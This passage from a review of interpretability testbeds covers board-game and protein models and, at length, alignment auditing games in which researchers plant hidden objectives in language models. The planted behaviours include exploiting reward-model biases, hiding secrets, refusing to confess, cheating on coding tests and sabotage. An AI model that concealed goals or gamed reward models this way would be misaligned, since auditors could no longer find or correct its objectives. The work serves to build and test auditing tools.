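Simon and Zou's test of protein latents uses the same logic as coverage, but its labels come from Swiss-Prot, which is missing some annotations. A latent that correctly detects an unannotated property can therefore count as a mistake. This doesn't happen in chess or Othello, because a program can compute a property's value for every position.

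Computed labels are also easy to revise. Nanda and colleagues could change "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" throughout their data by swapping the two labels on every other move. If a protein model represented a property that Swiss-Prot doesn't record, someone would have to annotate thousands of proteins, and perhaps run new experiments, to test for it.

Researchers can create new cases just as easily. Cao and colleagues made 34,546 versions of 3,923 Othello games, most differing from the original by a single move, and used the rules to identify exactly which were illegal. In a deep mutational scan, by contrast, every new variant needs a laboratory measurement.

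The best possible score is also certain. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so Garg could use 100% as the upper limit for probes. For the single-cell model scGPT, Garg had to estimate from samples how well anyone could predict the target from the measured data.

The rules can't supply a complete list of properties worth checking. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, although their list did not include that exact property. Once someone has thought of the property, a few lines of code can label it in every game.

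## The case for planted-objective auditing games

A main hope for interpretability is that it will reveal when a language model pursues a goal its developers don't know about. A method that finds knights in a chess model or binding sites in a protein model may not be able to do that. Auditing games test this ability directly, because investigators use the method to look for a goal that researchers have planted in a language model.

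*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes judging every auditing tool by how much more often investigators succeed when they have it. For example, developers of tools that compare a model before and after extra training usually check whether the reported differences look real. Marks would instead give the tool to an AI investigator and count how often the investigator works out what the extra training did. Under this standard, interpretability tools are judged against methods that never look inside the model, such as asking it questions.

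### A simple case: one secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one common noun without using the word. The noun doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

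They compared several ways of questioning the models with two ways of examining their internal activations. The logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer, and converts them into predictions of the next word. In the model whose secret was "smile", that word had a high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The second method took the most active latents of a ready-made SAE at layer 32 and matched each to a word. The table shows how often each method found a model's word in at least one of ten attempts.

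| Method | Models whose word it found |
| --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before any play | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of play | 70% |
| A second language model guesses from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35% |
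| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The logit lens gets five guesses in each of ten attempts, or up to 50 different words per model. Fifty random picks from the researchers' list of 1,000 nouns would succeed about 5% of the time, so the logit lens clearly detects the secret. But interpretability wasn't needed to win this game, because a second model that only read the hints did better with ten guesses. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that actively conceals an objective.

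A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added models that hold the user's gender as a secret and models that follow an encoded instruction without disclosing it. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of internal information from the original models, which had no secret, and gave it to the AI auditor. This didn't help the auditor, which suggests that the clues came from the planted secrets. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

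Internal methods helped in most of these tests, but making the model complete a prepared sentence worked better, with success rates above 90% for gender and encoded instructions. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret may then be absent from the activations though still in the weights, so a method that finds nothing hasn't necessarily failed.

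Other teams can reuse these models. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, tested language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations on them.

### An objective behind many habits

Planting a goal in a model is harder than planting a word. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. The planted goal resembles a known problem, since reward models have biases and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of doing what users want.

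They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to avoid revealing this goal. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits that all came from the same goal.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the process on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a simpler second stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Like the original team, they held out some biases to test whether they had planted a goal or only a collection of habits. They trained the model to exploit 46 biases and removed every example in which any of five others applied, although the synthetic documents still described those five.

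Suppose adding chocolate to recipes is one of the five held-out biases. The documents state that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher, but no training example has rewarded the model for adding it. We would expect the model to add chocolate if it had learned the general goal of scoring well with reward models, but not if it had learned only 46 separate habits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training on the 46 biases also increased exploitation of the five held-out ones.

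Another version of the model, trained on the same documents and then only on high-scoring responses, did not generalise to the held-out biases. The documents were therefore not enough on their own, which suggests that the first version was not only imitating what they describe.

The goal a model learns may still differ from the one its makers intended. Marks reports that the original model sometimes gets the intended goal wrong, for example by treating a reward model as part of a language model.

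### Four teams, then many agents

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what was planted. Three could inspect its internals and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to the training data. As Marks acknowledges, some of the synthetic documents more or less state the answer, so a team that finds one has almost won. The hard part is knowing what to search for. SAEs could provide leads, and the SAE in this game had been trained on the synthetic documents. But the losing team had neither the data nor the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

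Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed. A single agent found the planted goal in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Marks considers this perhaps the strongest evidence yet that interpretability is becoming useful for alignment. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game.

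Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, translate activations into readable text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), agents with this tool beat the baselines when auditing an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. This is better evidence that looking inside a model helps than the human game provided.

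In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on the original Llama, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. One of these is also active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploits a bias, whether it is quoting a country's population, adding needless decimals or recommending a film. They take this to mean that the model has a common mechanism for exploiting the different biases.

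But they knew the goal when they looked, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An investigator who saw it labelled "technical content" might well have ignored it.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A tool that works on one planted model may have succeeded by chance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering every user, becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

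The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target, and in most tests it has one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 set-ups has 896 runs, 16 per target.

Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. The agent can have the target continue an answer someone else has started (prefilling), write the user's next message (user sampling), or continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion). In the scaffolded versions of these tools, another model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. White-box tools, which include SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and steering, read or change the target's activations.

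| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools matched the scaffolded black-box ones. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering helped on some targets, while SAEs and the logit lens made little difference. These results depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

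SAEs did help in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation comes up. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, so the SAE's result looks impressive only when compared with chat alone.

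### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of the agent. They ran each tool on each target and asked a language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

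The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools can also distract the agent. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with the summaries followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never considered.

Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers to the test cases. Agents saw an SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for the cheating.

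An AuditBench score therefore measures a tool and an investigator together. On a chess model, Karvonen and colleagues could compare an SAE's latents directly with the board, so their results didn't depend on how well an investigator used the latents. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE captures the right information should use AuditBench's test without the agent. Testing whether the SAE would help in an audit requires the full game, but the result may change with a better agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

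Marks's proposal to treat success rates as a measure of progress drew two objections in the comments on the post. Richard Ngo argued that bad metrics are worse than none, and that researchers can rarely specify in advance which problems a major scientific advance will solve. Marks replied that this argument counts against setting any concrete problem, and asked why auditing games in particular are a bad one. Fabien Roger accepted the games but expected most tools to score close to 0% or 100% on a given model, so that small improvements would matter little. Results on the regulation model partly support this prediction. The best tools raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 15 in 16, but with the SAE it succeeded 8 times in 16, or 50%.

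### What the makers know

The people who plant an objective know one thing that an audit should find. As Marks points out, this allows them to measure recall. When auditors investigate an ordinary language model, researchers can check whether the reported problems are real, but nobody knows how many the auditors missed.

Training a model to have a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. All 56 Llama models in AuditBench show their planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, but the suite also has versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preset criteria to select the Qwen models that showed their documented behaviour clearly enough, and tested an auditing method on seven. If an auditor found nothing in a model that barely shows its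 planted behaviour, the testbed might be at fault.

It can also be unclear which description of a planted model is the right answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that adding these weights to a new model makes it describe its own behaviours. With the adapter, the replicated reward-model exploiter described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to please reward models. Under the rules of the original game this counts as a failure, even though all 16 descriptions are correct.

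With the same adapter, AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

The people who plant an objective don't know how the network carries it out. Gupta and colleagues can check a proposed circuit in an InterpBench network edge by edge, but nobody has a record of the replicated model's true mechanism to compare with the SAE feature that is active on so many biases.

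The makers also don't know what else the model learned. Marks describes the original model as less coherent than realistic ones, and strange in ways unrelated to its goal. In AuditBench, the researchers left the original Llama's quirks in place, so an agent can find a real problem and get no credit because nobody planted it.

Testing for false alarms requires a different set of models, because every AuditBench model has something planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves.

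Kane and colleagues also made a matching control for each of five planted models. Ten kinds of prompting brought out the hidden behaviour about equally often in planted models and controls. The researchers then trained 5% of each model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour, and the planted models learned it faster than the controls. Because each control differed from its partner only in the planted behaviour, this is good evidence that the method detects what was planted.

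### Nobody chose what a protein model learns

Simon and Zou could score their latents against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, while an AuditBench model comes with one documented behaviour. But nobody trained ESM-2 specifically to represent those concepts, so if no latent matches a concept, the model may never have learned it. Developers who plant an objective can check from the model's behaviour, before an audit, that it learned the objective.

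Biology has the advantage when a method finds something unexpected. With the viral DNA in Nucleotide Transformer, for example, researchers could look up the sequence and trace its origin. If an SAE suggests that an AuditBench model has a second, unplanned goal, the makers' records can't confirm it, so someone has to design new experiments to find out.

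## Do results on a testbed carry over to ordinary models?

Researchers test methods on protein models or planted models in the hope that the results will also hold for ordinary language models. The usual reason for expecting this is that the testbed is realistic. That can mean that the network learned its own solution to a broad prediction task, as ordinary models do, or that it does the kind of thing people want to understand, such as hiding a goal.

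Biological and board-game models acquire their abilities much as ordinary models do. ESM-2 and Othello-GPT learned to predict residues and moves from data, but neither converses with users or conceals its behaviour. Planted-objective models are more realistic in how they behave. A chatbot that secretly exploits reward models acts much as a misaligned model might, but its developers added that behaviour by training it on a narrow dataset after the rest of its training. Toy models and compiled transformers differ more from ordinary models in both learning and behaviour, although SynthSAEBench reproduces some patterns found in language models and InterpBench's networks have learned weights.

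### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a single subject often leaves that subject readable in the model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

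$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_j(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right)$$

They then translated $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j$ into words, and added it to the activations to see what the model would write. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its difference vector translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

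The study covered 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given these translations and sample texts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 82% of the models without sending any prompts, and for 91% when it could send each model five prompts. An agent that had no translations or texts but could send 50 prompts identified the subject for 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about cakes can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the activations' component along $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ with the original model's values. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. For the third, replacing unrelated directions also did damage, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

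Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The trace from narrow training was so strong that the agent did about as well when the "before" model had no chat training at all, which meant the difference also included the effects of chat training. A tool that reads such traces could therefore do very well on planted models and find nothing in an ordinary one.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts. In one model, however, it also weakened the planted belief. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

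### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

AuditBench's results also depend on how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or, more effectively, by using a method that also penalises confessions. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on transcripts with the stronger training.

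The tools' value also differed between groups. On the easiest group, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Some of this difference could be because the behaviours were stronger in some models than in others, which AuditBench doesn't control for.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did control for it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: giving false advice about baking cakes (such as using butter straight from the freezer), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

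They used transcripts, documents and preference pairs, each pair being a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each kind of data came in a pure version and a version that was half unrelated data, which makes six training methods. For the seventh, called integrated training, they repeated the preference training that OLMo's developers had used, but changed or added pairs so that less than 2.5% of the data showed the habit. This is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit. Three habits, two base models and seven methods make 42 models. Another 19 repeat some of these with reordered or regenerated training data, for a total of 61.

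For each habit, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the different versions showed it about equally often. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. In the main tests, they used all four on the difference between the planted model and the model it came from.

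The table shows the logit lens results for submarines in OLMo. Each score is the average total probability of words related to the habit. The table leaves out the models trained on documents, because an investigator could often guess their habit from ordinary output.

| Training method | Relevant prompts on which the habit appears | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
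| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, pure | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, pure | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

All five models mention submarines about equally often, yet their logit lens scores in the last layer differ by a factor of 20. The model trained on pure transcripts has the highest score in that layer and the lowest in the layer before it. A researcher who tested the logit lens on only one of these models, at one layer, could therefore find that it works well or poorly, depending on which model and layer they chose.

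Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. The training methods otherwise had no consistent order, and the one that made a habit easiest to find varied between habits and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Regenerating the submarine data with a language model lowered the scores, although the habit stayed about as strong. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps are probably not random noise. However, the team checked this only on the cake models, whose scores were mostly low.

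Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had reported. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The earlier result came from models trained on documents, which may respond differently to mixing. Szablewski and colleagues later found that about 36% of the chat data they had used for mixing was duplicated.

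The largest drop came from distillation. The team collected each planted model's answers to relevant prompts and trained a clean model from the other family on them. These students showed the habit about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students whose teachers were trained on preference pairs. This may be because the original training data has an unnatural style that makes the habit conspicuous, and the students are never trained on that data.

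The main results leave out SAEs because they gave too little signal. The team tested a ready-made SAE on 12 Gemma models and measured what share of the active latents had labels related to the habit. On unrelated prompts, only one model exceeded the noise level, with a share of 0.062 against a noise level of 0.057. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded it, but an auditor would have to know the topic already to choose those prompts. A different dictionary or layer might have done better.

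Models with a billion parameters may be too small for sophisticated deception, and a liking for Italian food only distantly resembles it. Even so, a method whose score depends this much on how a simple habit was trained should be tested on models trained in more than one way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using models made in many different ways, matching and reporting how strongly they show the behaviour, and including distilled models as difficult cases. But these difficult cases may not be realistic, because nobody knows whether a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training would be as hard to identify as a distilled habit or as easy as one trained with transcripts.

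### Can planted models be made more natural?

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking whether a planted model still resembles the original in its knowledge, chat quality, reasoning style and activations. They found that, among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

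Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models that have learned hidden yes-or-no rules, such as when to buy a car. The published models had lost some of their chat quality and much of their natural reasoning style. They retrained 80 of these models with preference pairs, which restored much of both. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most.

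So models closer to the original were easier to read, while integrated training, also meant to be more natural, made habits harder to find. These results need not conflict, since one concerns what a model retains and the other how its training data was made, and they rest mainly on different interpretability methods. But Wang and colleagues also got mixed results on their own models, which have planted biases in medical reasoning. The Jacobian lens revealed more in models with higher medical accuracy when the bias was racial (correlation 0.49), but less in models with better chat quality when the bias was about gender (−0.40). Resemblance to the original is therefore related to how easily a model can be read, but not in a consistent direction, and these correlations don't establish causes.

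Their recommended remedy is to average the weights of the planted and original models:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In a model with a bias about age, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Reducing $q$ further, towards the original model, restored more of its medical accuracy and reasoning style, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count as planted. They advise against mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning style less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing could do little to help.

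Another option is to find a language model that conceals something no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Qwen3 models, which their developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often give false answers on these topics but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that the facts are stored in the models.

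SAEs had helped auditors with some planted models, but here the team found no evidence that they work. Most of the features it examined only reflected the words that activated them. The two results are hard to compare because both the model and the SAE were different. Probes did better. The team trained them on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, and none of the statements were about the censored topics. On one of the two models, the probes detected false answers nearly as well as the model did when asked to judge its own answers, but on the other they did worse.

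### What protein and language models share

Results on biological models may not carry over because the subject matter is different, and a method that works on proteins could fail on conversations. The best evidence against this worry is that some of the same mechanisms appear in both biological models and language models.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein models handle repeats. Many proteins contain two copies of the same segment, and mutations have gradually made the copies different. The team hid one residue in one copy and had models predict it. ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, was right 99.0% of the time when the copies were identical and 79.0% when they differed. ESM-C did about as well.

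To find the circuit, the researchers replaced amino acids in the other copy of each protein's repeat with similar ones, then estimated which components caused the change in the prediction. A circuit of about 17% of ESM-3's components kept 85% of its performance on imperfect repeats. This circuit also handled perfect repeats, but the circuits for perfect repeats did not fully handle imperfect ones.

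The circuit works in three stages:

1. In the early layers, some attention heads look a fixed number of positions to either side, and some neurons respond to particular amino acids or to groups of similar ones. Together they build up a description of each position's surroundings.
2. In the middle layers, induction heads find the matching position in the other copy and copy its residue.
3. In the last layers, feed-forward neurons adjust the prediction.

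The first two stages closely resemble the pair of attention heads that a language model uses to complete "Mr D" with "urs". The second head in that pair is an induction head. The protein model can also use what comes after the gap, and it tolerates mutations. Many of its neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another during evolution, and biologists' alignment programs rely on the same groups.

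This is good evidence that ordinary training produces similar mechanisms on very different data, and that tools developed for language models can find them. It is weaker evidence that the tools find every mechanism. The team sorted 149 important attention heads using measures that included one for induction, and got 99 heads that attend to positions at fixed distances, 43 that favour certain amino acids and 7 induction heads. An unfamiliar kind of mechanism might not have stood out. The team also had no independent record of the circuit, so they had to rely on faithfulness, which Geng and colleagues found can favour the wrong circuit.

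In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced a simpler prediction in the smallest ESM-2 model, the one used in *InterPLM*. Cells start building proteins with the amino acid methionine, so most protein sequences begin with it. When they hid the first residue of 500 proteins that begin with a different amino acid, the model still predicted methionine for most of them.

The methionine prediction comes mainly from one attention head in the last layer, which reads a signal favouring methionine from the marker at the start of every sequence. Earlier heads supply the information that makes it do this at the first position. Other circuits, which respond to the rest of the protein, compete with this signal. When the hidden residue came before a chain of alanines, methionine remained the top prediction until alanine overtook it at a chain length of about nine or ten. When the team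 ran the methionine circuit without its competitors, it predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the protein, versus 0% for the full model.

A researcher who tested ESM-2 only on proteins that begin with methionine might conclude that it recognises the right first residue from the evidence, when it is actually predicting methionine by default. A chatbot's confident answer could also come from either recognition or a default, so a method that can tell the two apart in ESM-2 is worth trying on chatbots. It is uncertain whether the method would still work, because the ESM-2 model is so small.

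### What proteins leave out

Protein models work with about 20 amino acids, so Pomerants and colleagues could check every neuron against every amino acid. Single amino acids were the most common match. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, and no comparably short list covers them, let alone the ideas people express with them.

The ESM models also fill in gaps using the sequence on both sides, whereas a chatbot writes one token at a time, building on what it has already written. ESM-2 therefore can't be used to test a method for detecting whether a chatbot is planning ahead. Some DNA models, such as Evo 2, predict in order, but like the ESM models they have no conversation partner.

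The most important difference for AI safety is that protein models such as ESM-2 can make mistakes but have no goals to conceal and nobody to deceive. Success on proteins is a reason to trust a method to find features and circuits that arose in ordinary training, but it is almost no evidence about whether the method would expose a model that was hiding its intentions.

### Comparing rankings

Researchers could test directly whether results carry over. They would apply the same methods to several testbeds, rank the methods on each, and check whether the rankings agree. For $n$ methods whose ranks on two testbeds differ by $d_i$, the rank correlation is

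$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five methods rank the same on both testbeds except for one swap between neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.9. Random rankings would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time and 0.7 about 12% of the time, so a comparison of so few methods can't show much. Existing results are not encouraging. White-box tools beat chat alone on one group of AuditBench models and lost to it on another, and one team ranked Matryoshka SAEs first while another ranked them last on the same synthetic data.

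Even if testbeds agree on which methods work best, they could all be unrealistic in the same way. Their rankings also have to match how well the methods do on real cases, in which an ordinary model has a property that nobody planted and researchers have established by other means what it is. Researchers could then give a saved copy of the model and different methods to investigators who don't know the answer, and count how often each method leads to it. The viral DNA in Nucleotide Transformer could serve as such a case for biology, and the censored Qwen models come close to one for language.

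With enough cases from language models, researchers could check which testbed's ranking best predicted the results. If the ranking from protein models did better than AuditBench's, that would suggest that a natural origin matters more than a realistic subject. If AuditBench's did better, its artificially planted behaviours would be less of a problem than critics of narrow fine-tuning fear.

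## How much of the answer is known?

Comparing rankings across testbeds makes sense only if the scores behind them are right, which depends on how much of the answer is known. Measuring recall requires a list of things that are present, which can be short if it is a fair sample. Measuring precision also requires knowing that anything not on the list is absent. This table orders the testbeds from the most complete answer to the least.

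| Testbed | What researchers know | What they don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy models and compiled transformers | Every feature or component, and what it does | Nothing |
| Board-game models | Any property of the board that someone can define, for every position | How the model computes its predictions |
| Planted-objective models | The planted goal or habit | The mechanism, and whatever else the model learned |
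| Biological models | Some properties of some proteins, genes and cells | The mechanism, and many of the labels |

InterpBench's trained networks belong slightly below the rest of the first row because some of their computation may happen outside the intended circuit. SynthSAEBench has no network, but it has a complete list of features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can match every latent to its closest true feature and measure what fraction of the latents track different features.

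Biological models rank last on how much of the answer is known, even though Swiss-Prot covers hundreds of concepts and an auditing game usually has one planted item. If no latent matches a concept, the protein model may never have learned it, and a latent that is active on an unlabelled residue may be correctly marking a concept that the annotations miss.

### The open-world problem

If a program checks a chess position and finds no knight on f3, there is none. In a biological database, however, a missing annotation does not mean that the function is absent, as Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2012) stress in *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*. Database researchers call this the open-world assumption.

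Thomas and colleagues give the example of MAP4K2, a gene whose human and mouse versions share 94% of their sequence. An earlier study had rated the two as only 5% similar in function. Gene Ontology listed 45 terms for the human gene, mostly about signalling, and 13 for the mouse gene, mostly about moving material around the cell. They argue that the two genes probably do the same job, and that nobody had tested the mouse version for signalling.

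They also found that biologists tend to run different kinds of experiments on different species, so the gaps in the database are not random. The existing labels may therefore not be a fair sample of the truth, which matters when measuring recall.

Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, warn that counting every prediction missing from the database as a false positive biases results. They studied 1,093 Gene Ontology terms that had enough annotations to train a predictor in 2013, but 846 of these had too few in 2005. As a partial remedy, they repeated their tests on gene products with at least five annotations, which are likely to have fewer missing labels.

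A model can give the right answer before a database contains it. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, trained a chat model to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. They asked it about TMEM68, a human protein with no experimental function annotation before November 2022. In 2023, laboratory experiments showed that TMEM68 makes a type of fat, and that mutating one residue, His130, stops this.

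The model had received no site label for this protein. When it named the function, it gave more attention to His130 than to any of the other 323 residues. Erasing the model's stored information about His130 lowered its probability of calling the protein catalytic from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing the information about any of 24 control residues made almost no difference. A test based on the annotations of early 2022 would have counted His130 as a false positive.

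Lu and colleagues don't present this as a discovery, since comparing the protein with related enzymes would also have pointed to His130. They chose this one protein, and across 369 other enzymes the model's attention identified known active sites only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each residue is buried.

### What missing labels do to a score

In a hypothetical protein dataset, 360 of 1,000 residues are in helices. A latent is active on 340 residues, 320 of them in helices. Annotators have labelled only 150 of the 360 helix residues, and the latent is active on 133 of those 150.

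| | All 360 helix residues labelled | Only 150 labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 320/340 = 0.94 | 133/340 = 0.39 |
| Recall | 320/360 = 0.89 | 133/150 = 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model and the latent have not changed. Recall is the same because the 150 labels are a fair sample of the helices. Precision drops sharply because the latent now has 207 apparent false positives, 187 of which are unlabelled helix residues.

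More generally, suppose that annotators label a random share $c$ of the $H$ true residues, and that a latent is active on $D$ residues, $T$ of them correctly. Its expected score is then roughly

$$F_1 = \frac{2cT}{D + cH}.$$

For a perfect latent, $D = T = H$ and the score is $2c/(1+c)$. In the example, $c$ is about 0.42, so a perfect helix latent would score only 0.59. If annotators have labelled less than a third of the residues, a perfect latent scores below 0.5, the threshold Simon and Zou required for a match.

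Researchers could still compare methods if incomplete labels lowered every latent's score by the same amount, but labels that cluster in well-studied proteins can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second latent responds only to helices in one well-studied family. It is active on 150 residues, all of them in helices, and 130 of these have labels. Against the complete truth, it finds fewer than half of the helix residues and has an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for the first latent. Against the partial labels, it scores 0.87 and the first latent scores 0.54.

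### Helices and strands in Boltz-1

Jedryszek and colleagues measured this effect in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Its 48-layer trunk processes the sequence, and a diffusion module then generates the atoms' positions, starting from noise. They trained linear probes on the trunk's activations to detect helices and strands, and scored the probes in two ways.

One set of labels came from Swiss-Prot, which records helices and strands only where experiments have established them. The other came from DSSP, a program that labels every residue in a structure as helix, strand or coil (neither). The structures given to DSSP were predictions from AlphaFold, another model.

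| | Helix | Strand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe's F1 against DSSP labels | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probe's F1 against Swiss-Prot | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Share of apparent false positives that DSSP assigns to that state | 90% | 61% |
| The same share among all unannotated residues | 36% | 10% |

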